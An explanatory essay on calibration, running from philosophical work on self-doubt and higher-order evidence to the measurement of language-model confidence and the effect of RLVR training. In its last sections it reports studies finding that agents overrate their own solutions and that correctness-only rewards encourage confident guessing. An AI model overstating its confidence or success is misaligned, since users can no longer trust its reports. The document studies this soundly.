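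Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply differently in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. They reject Belot's way of measuring what is typical because it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In the game, if the digits stand for coin tosses, the second player can add enough heads to take their share above 99%, then enough tails on her next turn to take it below 1%. So in a typical string, by Belot's measure, the share of heads never settles down, but with a fair coin it settles at 50% with probability 1. This is a good reason not to expect the strings that defeat a reasoner merely because they are typical. It doesn't explain why the reasoner should have to give them zero probability, which was Belot's main complaint.

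### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Real reasoners often have specific grounds for doubting themselves. In an example from *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010), a medical resident prescribes a treatment, and a nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. The nurse's remark is evidence about how reliable his reasoning is, rather than about which treatment is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) presents a case that philosophers often discuss. Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Given her gauges and maps, one of the two answers is 99% likely to be right. She does the calculation and correctly concludes that she has enough. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves a person feeling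 clear-headed. Pilots doing this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

The altitude matters only because it bears on whether she read the fuel evidence correctly. It isn't evidence about the fuel itself, so a colleague on the ground with the same figures could ignore it, but a faulty fuel gauge would matter to both of them.

Many philosophers think her credence should fall. On the simplest version of this view, it should match her expected reliability, which is 50%. Christensen supports lowering it with the case of a volunteer who solves an easy logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get almost all such puzzles wrong, though they feel normal. If the other 20% get them right, his credence in his answer should drop to about 20%. He can't argue that his answer is plainly correct and so he must be immune,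 because he has watched videos of drugged people who were just as sure of absurd answers.

Suppose 100 pilots make Aisha's calculation at her altitude, and 50 get it right. If they all stay 99% confident in their answers, they are overconfident by 49 percentage points. If they all drop to 50%, they are calibrated, and they would score better under any proper scoring rule (one that gives forecasters their best average score when they report their true credence). Asking the colleague on the ground is better still. If he is right 99% of the time and his mistakes are independent of hers, his agreement raises the odds that she is right from even to 99 to 1.

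A drawback of this view is that Aisha has to set aside good evidence. In the logic puzzle, the premises entail the answer, and no fact about a drug can change that. The simple rule also treats good and bad reasoning alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes two people who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, Anton correctly and Ana incorrectly. Both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Ana's mistake makes no difference to how rational she is. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz proposed that each should instead be 60% confident in whichever conclusion the evidence really supports. Ana can't follow that advice, because she doesn't know which conclusion that is.

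### Should the pilot follow the fuel evidence anyway?

Other philosophers hold that Aisha should stay confident, since the altitude has no bearing on the fuel. Some, such as Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think she can also doubt her reasoning. She would then think, "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't support that." Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while judging it likely to be irrational.

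Horowitz objects that akrasia would let Aisha conclude that her reasoning is reliable without ever checking her fuel. On each flight she could conclude that she had enough fuel, treat that conclusion as true, and count her calculation as a success. After twenty flights she would have a perfect record and could dismiss the danger of hypoxia. Defenders of a "steadfast" view avoid the conflict by saying she should dismiss the warning straight away. This looks dogmatic to most people, and it would be reckless for her to fly passengers across the Pacific on that basis.

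Miriam Schoenfield explains the dispute by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Suppose someone has to leave at 10:30 but always runs half an hour late. The best plan for her to follow is "leave at 10:30", but she should make the plan "leave at 10" so that she actually leaves at 10:30. Similarly, "believe what the evidence supports" is the best plan for a pilot who can carry it out, but a pilot who makes that plan while short of oxygen will believe what the evidence seems to her to support. This is a strong argument for lowering the credence in practice, because Aisha can't tell from the inside whether she is one of the 50 pilots who got it right. It doesn't settle whether a reasoner who never makes mistakes would need to do the same. Christensen thinks she would, because even a perfect reasoner could receive misleading evidence that she was impaired.

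### When the argument itself may be wrong

A scientific argument can fail in the same way as a pilot's calculation. When an expert calculates that a disaster has one chance in a billion, the figure is really the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, list three ways it could be unsound: the underlying theory may be false, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

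P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an expert calculates that X has a one in a billion chance of happening, but the argument behind that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, X has a 1% chance. The probability that the argument is sound and X happens is about 0.000000001, and the probability that the argument is flawed and X happens is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the expert's figure. Lowering the expert's figure to one in a trillion would change the total by almost nothing, but making the argument ten times less likely to be flawed would cut it to about one in a million.

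Ord and colleagues tested the idea on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster, but nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics. If the argument had one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a million chance of disaster, the total chance of disaster would be one in a billion, which is 10³¹ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

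The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of the disaster if the argument fails. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe doesn't mean the bridge will fall. The estimate should reflect whatever else is known about X apart from the argument, and a second argument that relies on different premises can lower it. In the first example, lowering it from 1% to one in a million would reduce the total probability to about two in a billion.

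### Does the doubt ever stop?

The one-in-a-thousand estimate for a flaw is itself a judgement that could be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analyst made that estimate carelessly, and that the true chance of a flaw would then be 5%. The overall chance of a flaw becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, and the probability of disaster rises to about one in 17,000, though the 10% is also open to question.

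David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that doubting one's reasoning, then doubting that assessment, and so on, would reduce every belief to nothing. If each new level of doubt multiplied a credence by 0.9, ten levels would take it from certainty to 35%, and further levels would take it towards zero. But doubt about an estimate needn't always push it the same way. If the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, the average is still 0.1%, and the probability of disaster doesn't change. The regress is a bigger problem for very small probabilities, because an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion but too low by far more.

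A similar regress affects rules of reasoning. If evidence of impairment can override Aisha's rule for reading her gauges, then evidence might also override her rule for handling evidence of impairment. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this leads either to an endless hierarchy of rules or to a rule that no evidence can override, and takes this as a reason to reject the idea of overriding. Adam Elga instead stops the regress by exempting the most basic principles from doubt. Someone with reason to doubt all of her reasoning at once would have to use that same reasoning to act on the doubt.

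In practice, a reasoner can often estimate how reliable a calculation is from the track record of similar ones, and stop there. People can count how often published calculations of a given kind later turn out to contain serious errors, without relying on the calculation in question. The count may be imprecise, and the reasoner has to decide which past calculations are comparable, but it gives a numerical estimate of how likely the calculation is to be seriously wrong.

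### Long arguments

The chance of a flaw grows with the length of an argument. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, 50 steps that are each 99% reliable have about a 60% chance of all being right, about the same as the ten steps at 95% described earlier. With 100 steps, the chance falls to 37%. To be 95% sure that every step of a 50-step argument is right, a reasoner needs each step to be about 99.9% reliable.

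Errors are often not independent. Suppose that in one argument out of 50 the reasoner misunderstands the problem and gets half the steps wrong, and that otherwise it makes no mistakes. The average step is still 99% reliable, but the whole argument is sound 98% of the time, rather than the 60% calculated by assuming independent errors. The 60% figure can also underestimate the chance that the conclusion is true, because a wrong step may not affect the result.

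If a check catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and that of the 50-step argument rises from 60% to 95%. Re-reading the argument may help much less, because a reasoner who misunderstood a definition the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

Deriving the answer by a different route is a better check. Suppose each of two derivations reaches the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten wrong answers at random. Both are right 36% of the time and agree on a wrong answer only 1.6% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right about 96% of the time. This calculation assumes the derivations fail independently. If both start from the same false premise, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

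### Uncertainty about logical facts

Whether a calculation contains a mistake is a question of logic and arithmetic. Standard probability theory doesn't allow doubt about such questions, because it requires a coherent reasoner to give every logical truth a probability of 1. For example, the definition of pi determines whether the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7, so a coherent reasoner's credence that it is must be 0 or 1. But a sensible person would say 10%, because nobody has computed the digit.

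*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses this problem with a procedure called a logical inductor. It assigns a credence to every statement in a formal language and revises its credences day by day, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. The credences work like prices, so a ticket that pays 1 if a statement is true costs 0.30 when the credence is 30%. The procedure must set these prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

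Under this condition, if no efficient strategy can predict the distant digits of pi better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% for digits that are still too hard to compute. A logical inductor also comes to trust its later prices. Suppose its credence in a statement today were only 60%, conditional on its credence next year being above 80%. A trader could arrange to buy at 60 and sell next year at more than 80. If such chances kept recurring, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the gap must shrink towards zero. The logical inductor therefore learns to treat its later credences as at least as well informed as its current ones. It can do this without proving that its own reasoning is sound, and no consistent formal theory of arithmetic can prove its own soundness.

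Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of calibration. In suitable sequences of statements that the procedure gives a probability of about 80%, the share that are true keeps returning to about 80%. This theorem is about the procedure's actual performance, whereas Dawid's result is only about the forecaster's own certainty that he will be calibrated.

However, all these guarantees hold only in the limit. They put no bound on how long the credences take to become good, and on any particular day a credence may be badly wrong. The procedure is also far too slow to be practical. The self-trust applies only to a future self that runs the same procedure with more time to think, so it wouldn't help a pilot who is short of oxygen.

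### Why skill doesn't guarantee calibration

A reasoner that gets better at solving problems will be right more often, but its calibration also depends on how confident it is. A novice who is right 60% of the time and 60% confident is better calibrated than an expert who is right 90% of the time and 98% confident, though the expert's answers are more useful. A reasoner can become more skilled but worse calibrated if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy. Experiments have found that language models can become more confident in wrong answers as they reason for longer.

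A reasoner that is good at checking its arguments can still be overconfident in the ones that pass. Suppose 60% of its arguments are sound, and its checks catch 90% of the unsound ones and never reject a sound one. An argument that passes then has about a 94% chance of being sound, but the reasoner can't tell which of the passing arguments are unsound. If it takes finding no mistake as proof that there is none, it will be overconfident by about six points. Better checks would narrow that gap, but it may widen again if the reasoner moves on to harder problems.

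A forecaster can also be calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones. Dawid notes that forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day gives perfect calibration. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, a result *Calibeating* calls classic and surprising. Their method adjusts forecasts using past forecasts and outcomes, adds some randomness, and needs no knowledge of meteorology. The randomness matters because no coherent prior can be sure of calibration against every possible sequence, as Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). For example, if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and never otherwise, the forecaster is wrong by at least 50 points every day.

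## How is the calibration of a language model measured?

Researchers check whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. They also check whether its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, because a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell them apart. Both checks require a measure of the model's confidence, and the available methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

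### Token probabilities

The cheapest method uses the probabilities that the model computes while writing. If an answer consists of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, its probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where x is all the text before the answer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 here. This takes only one run of the model, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

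Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model writes that exact wording. A correct answer can score low because the model divides its probability between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Text the model has just written can also raise the score of a wrong answer. If a chain of thought ends with "so the length is 3 inches", the model is almost certain to answer "3 inches", whatever the true length.

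Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. On 3,900 questions, the answer-token probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.498 when it answered directly and 0.141 when it reasoned first. When the researchers blanked out every mention of the final answer in the chain of thought and recomputed the probabilities, the score rose to 0.475. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The results were less clear on math questions, where blanking out random tokens did a lot of damage, perhaps because it removed steps that the answer depended on.

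Models that handle only text have the same problem. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B-Thinking a set of hard math problems, and it got 19% wrong. Its answer-token confidence exceeded its accuracy by 19 points, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on right and wrong answers alike. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a model usually goes from no clear guess to its final answer within a single sentence. One Gemma 4 model often reached that sentence after only 13–23% of its chain of thought, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

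For every model and test they tried, Ma and colleagues found a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy when they averaged token probabilities over the whole chain of thought than when they used the answer alone. But an average token probability isn't an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with an average of about 80% on both an easy test, where the model got 82% right, and a hard one, where it got 35% right. The close match on the easy test may therefore be a coincidence.

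### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 requires access only to its text, but models use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies, and that none of the six models they mainly studied used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. When they told models to use only the range from 60 to 100, the replies still clustered near the top.

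Because of this clustering, a user has few thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight confidence values, and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. A user who discarded the least confident 23.6% of the labels would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user would have to discard 39.7%, because the model gave no confidence value between those two thresholds.

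When the token probabilities are available, researchers can average the confidence scores that the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a model had a 0.6 probability of writing 95 and a 0.4 probability of writing 85, its averaged confidence would be 91%, whichever number it wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues used this method on four datasets and got at least 630 distinct confidence values on each, compared with at most 12 from plain replies. With the averaged values, a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels.

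The wording of the request also matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats and found almost no correlation (−0.07) between the confidences from two of them. Some researchers ask for confidence in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points.

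Researchers can also apply Keeling and Street's true-or-false method to the model's own answer. They divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", and usually call the result P(True). This value is continuous and doesn't depend directly on how the model worded its answer, but the method requires token probabilities and a second query.

### Agreement among repeated answers

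One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and take the share of answers that match the most common one. This method requires only the model's text, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, and with four samples the confidence can take only four values.

Agreement is less vulnerable to the inflation that affects token probabilities, because each sample has its own chain of thought. A model that reaches different answers on different tries gets a low agreement score, however certain each answer looked after the reasoning. In Welch and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised the ranking score for agreement from 0.345 to 0.684 on visual math problems, but lowered it from 0.525 to 0.264 on identifying breeds of cats and dogs.

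Counting matches is harder when answers are sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the samples by meaning first. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each one entails the other. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

When token probabilities are available, pᵢ can instead be the total probability of the answers in the group. Entropy is zero if every sample has the same meaning, and highest if they all differ. Five samples that fall into groups of two, one, one and one have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.92 bits using base-2 logarithms. Some researchers divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to get a scale from 0 to 1, as in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026). In this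 example, the result is 0.83.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports these same shares for a small model on a multiple-choice question, although the model had written one of the letters with almost no token-level uncertainty. The prompt or the sampling settings presumably differed between the two measurements, because a model that gives one letter a probability above 0.999 would hardly ever produce four different letters in five tries under the same conditions.

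Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than entropy computed on the wording alone. But the method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when a television service was launched, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted these as different answers.

A more serious weakness is that checking whether samples agree can't detect an error the model makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan et al., 2025) reports that in some datasets, when all samples agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. The problem is especially bad on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while probes did much better.

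### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, and predicts whether the model's answer is right. It requires full access to the model and a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it takes very little compute to run, and it can in principle catch errors that the model repeats every time.

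The main risk is that the probe learns something specific to its training questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a probe whose confidence was off by an average of 10 points on questions like those in its training set and 38 points on other tests. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a similar classifier did worse on unfamiliar datasets, and that semantic entropy beat it even on familiar ones. *The Confidence Manifold* found that probes beat semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, probably because that test collects errors that models make consistently. Farquhar and colleagues think many of the errors in their own tests were arbitrary and changed from sample to sample.

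### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 24 of them are right. Its overall accuracy is 66%.

A reliability diagram sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In this example, the answers given with 60% confidence are on the diagonal, while those given with 90% confidence are 20 percentage points below it because only 70% of them are right.

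Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The example gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A model that gave 66% confidence on each of the same 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* gives this as a reason not to report ECE alone.

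### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60%, they cost 0.16 and 0.36. The example averages 0.246, which is worse than the 0.224 that a model would get by giving 66% every time.

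The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this score into three parts. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, and ā is the overall accuracy, then

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(conf(b) − acc(b))² − Σ (n_b / N)(acc(b) − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

These parts are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, 0.024 in the example. Resolution is the credit for separating questions the model does well on from those it does badly on. It is only 0.0024 because the two groups' accuracies are 10 points apart. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.2244. The constant 66% scores better because the model's credit for distinguishing 90% from 60% is a tenth of its penalty for overconfidence.

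### What makes a scoring rule proper?

The Brier score is proper because forecasters get their best expected score by being honest. If an answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 90% gives 0.25.

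Scoring a model by the absolute difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) rewards exaggerated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30.

ECE isn't proper either. Suppose a forecaster has given 60 predictions a confidence of 90%, and 42 came true. She now makes 60 more predictions that she knows will come true. If she honestly gives them 100%, her overall ECE will be 0.10. If she gives them 90%, it will be 0.05, because her new underconfidence cancels some of her old overconfidence.

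The log score is another proper rule. It is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, averaged over all answers, and lower is again better. The example model scores 0.728, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving every answer 50% confidence. Its Brier score of 0.246 is slightly better than the 0.250 it would get that way. The results differ because the log score penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer scores 2.3 at 90% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinity at 100%, whereas the Brier score for a single answer can never exceed 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers at 100% would therefore make its log score infinite, unless the researchers capped the confidence just below 100%.

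### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(q_right > q_wrong) + ½ P(q_right = q_wrong)

The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for confidence that carries no information. The example has 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which make 2,244 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and the same confidence in 1,140. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55.

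About half of those pairs are ties, which shows how much information a model can lose by using only a few values. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's written number with the average over its digit probabilities. This raised AUROC on math problems from 0.644 to 0.765 without further training.

AUROC does not measure whether a model's confidence levels match its accuracy. Each row of the following table describes the same 100 answers, 66 of which are correct.

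| Confidence given | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| 66% on every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.50 |
| 70% on the 60 answers, 60% on the 40 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.636 | 0.55 |
| 100% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 0.27 | 0.218 | 0.547 | 1 |

The model in the last row has the worst ECE, but a user who noticed the pattern could avoid every error by rejecting answers given with 80% confidence. Real models show less extreme versions of this contrast. On one question-answering test, Damani and colleagues found that answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36, while their probe had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10.

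### How the scores can mislead

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 91% confidence and gets them all right, then gives 50 answers with 99% confidence and gets 45 right. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero. With twenty, the groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.09. Merging bins can never raise ECE, because it only lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

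Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% on 60 answers and 60% on 40 would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, because its accuracy in each group would vary by chance. The ECE of 0.12 in the worked example is too large for chance to explain. But the difference between 70% and 60% accuracy in the two groups is only about one standard error, so 100 answers are too few to show that the model is right more often when it is more confident.

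All of the scores also depend on the questions. Qwen3-8B-Thinking's answer-token confidence was near 100% on every test that Ma, Schell and colleagues gave it, so its ECE was its error rate, 0.028 on an easy test and 0.190 on a hard one. A model can thus improve its ECE by becoming more accurate, without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. Mixing easy and hard questions can easily inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then gives 30% on 100 hard ones and gets 30 right. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.81 across the combined set.

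A model may also act on a different confidence from the one it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. The activations therefore contain information missing from the stated confidence, but this doesn't show that the information affects what the model does. An experimenter can test this by letting the model decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A model that states 60% and still answers is either acting on a higher confidence or handling the stakes badly. Varying the penalty helps to distinguish the two. A model that starts declining a question only when the penalty passes nine points is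 acting as though it were 90% sure of its answer.

### Which score suits which purpose?

Someone who takes a model's stated probability at face value, such as a doctor reading "80% likely", needs the model to be well calibrated. The reliability diagram is the most useful summary for this reader, provided it shows how many answers are in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a reasonable shorthand when the samples are large and the bins are the same for every model compared.

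Someone deciding which answers to check by hand needs good discrimination, which AUROC measures. The accuracy–rejection curve is a more direct measure. It plots accuracy on the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones. When a method gives only a few distinct confidence values, researchers have to draw the curve in steps, because a sloping line between two points implies thresholds that the method doesn't offer. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods by the area under this curve and found that agreement among samples ranked first when they used sloping lines but last when they used steps.

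A proper scoring rule is safest for comparing whole systems or training one, because a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. The Brier score suits everyday questions, while the log score is better when the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, as it does in estimating the risk of a rare disaster. Both scores also reward accuracy, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model's calibration has improved should report the reliability and resolution terms separately.

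## How well do current models know when they are right?

Recent language models are usually more confident in their answers than their accuracy warrants, and the gap depends heavily on the task. On mixed quiz questions, the models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average. On long programming tasks, the gap is several times larger. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied agents, programs that let a language model work through a task in many steps using tools such as file search, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Agents that reviewed finished solutions gave them a 61% to 77% chance of working on average, but only 22% to 35% of the solutions worked.

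### What training does to confidence

Early large models were fairly well calibrated before developers tuned them into assistants. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The two matched closely after pre-training, when the model had only learnt to predict text, but much less closely after later tuning. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), asked models to judge whether their own answers were right. The models did this poorly without examples in the prompt, but much better with up to 20.

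Reasoning models are often trained further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. They then tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition for American high-school students. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Accuracy also improved, but not by enough to justify the extra confidence.

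Results from one small model on one competition are weak evidence, but *CALIBER* reports similar results for two other models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model before and after RLVR on math problems, and had it state its confidence after each answer. The test questions came from BigMathDigits (problems like those in training), GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (facts that these models rarely know).

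| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 7B | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| BigMathDigits | 30B | 75.1% → 83.3% | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.609 → 0.528 |
| GPQA | 7B | 35.7% → 38.6% | 0.419 → 0.609 | 0.584 → 0.503 |
| GPQA | 30B | 54.0% → 59.9% | 0.248 → 0.400 | 0.626 → 0.503 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 62.9% → 64.5% | 0.276 → 0.317 | 0.763 → 0.674 |
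| TriviaQA | 30B | 52.6% → 57.4% | 0.298 → 0.418 | 0.597 → 0.509 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.1% → 4.9% | 0.720 → 0.789 | 0.592 → 0.627 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 3.6% → 5.1% | 0.887 → 0.942 | 0.583 → 0.506 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all eight comparisons, and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell in seven. After training, the larger model's ECE was almost the same as its error rate on every test. On GPQA, for example, it got 40.1% of answers wrong and had an ECE of 0.400. This match, together with an AUROC close to 0.5, suggests that the model reported nearly 100% confidence in every answer.

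The smaller model's calibration error on math barely changed, but this isn't reassuring, because its confidence had almost no room to rise. Its accuracy and calibration error before training imply that it was already about 97% confident on average.

### Why a reward for correctness makes guessing free

RLVR typically gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one. Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 problems and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will average 62 points if it guesses and 60 if it admits ignorance. Someone acting on the answers would probably prefer 40 admissions of ignorance to two lucky guesses and 38 errors.

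The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't correct a model that overstates it. But this doesn't explain why confidence rises.

Ma, Wen and colleagues offer a proof that the best policy under this reward puts all its probability on a single correct response, but they show only that such a policy is one of the best. A model that divided its probability evenly among 50 correct responses would also be right every time and earn the same reward. RLVR therefore allows a model to collapse onto one response but doesn't require it to.

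In practice, reinforcement learning does tend to make a model's answers less varied. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which this happened. Suppose a model used to give five different answers to a hard question, and after training it gives the same one every time. Its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples will now both suggest near-certainty, even if that answer is wrong.

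Stated confidence could also rise because a model is trained for accuracy. This follows from the equations of Ma, Wen and colleagues, who assume that a model's more confident attempts at a question are more often right. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and it states 90% confidence on those and 80% on the others, for an average of 85%. If training raises the share of right attempts to 70%, average confidence rises to 87%.

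On that problem, the model has become better calibrated, because its accuracy rose by 20 points and its confidence by only two. But it may also have learnt to state higher confidence in general, which is unwarranted on unfamiliar questions where its accuracy hasn't improved. The table is consistent with this explanation, since calibration error rose least on the math problems that resembled the training data. But the table doesn't prove the explanation, because the smaller model's confidence on math was already near the maximum.

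### Does thinking longer help?

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, although we might expect the opposite because reasoning models are commonly trained with RLVR. They compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through a question, considered how sure it was of its answer, and chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on every calibration score in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

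Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen got 72.7% right and its ordinary counterpart got 71.8%, but the reasoning model's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model chose one of two confidence levels, centred on 85% and 95%, for more than 80% of its answers. The reasoning model used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%.

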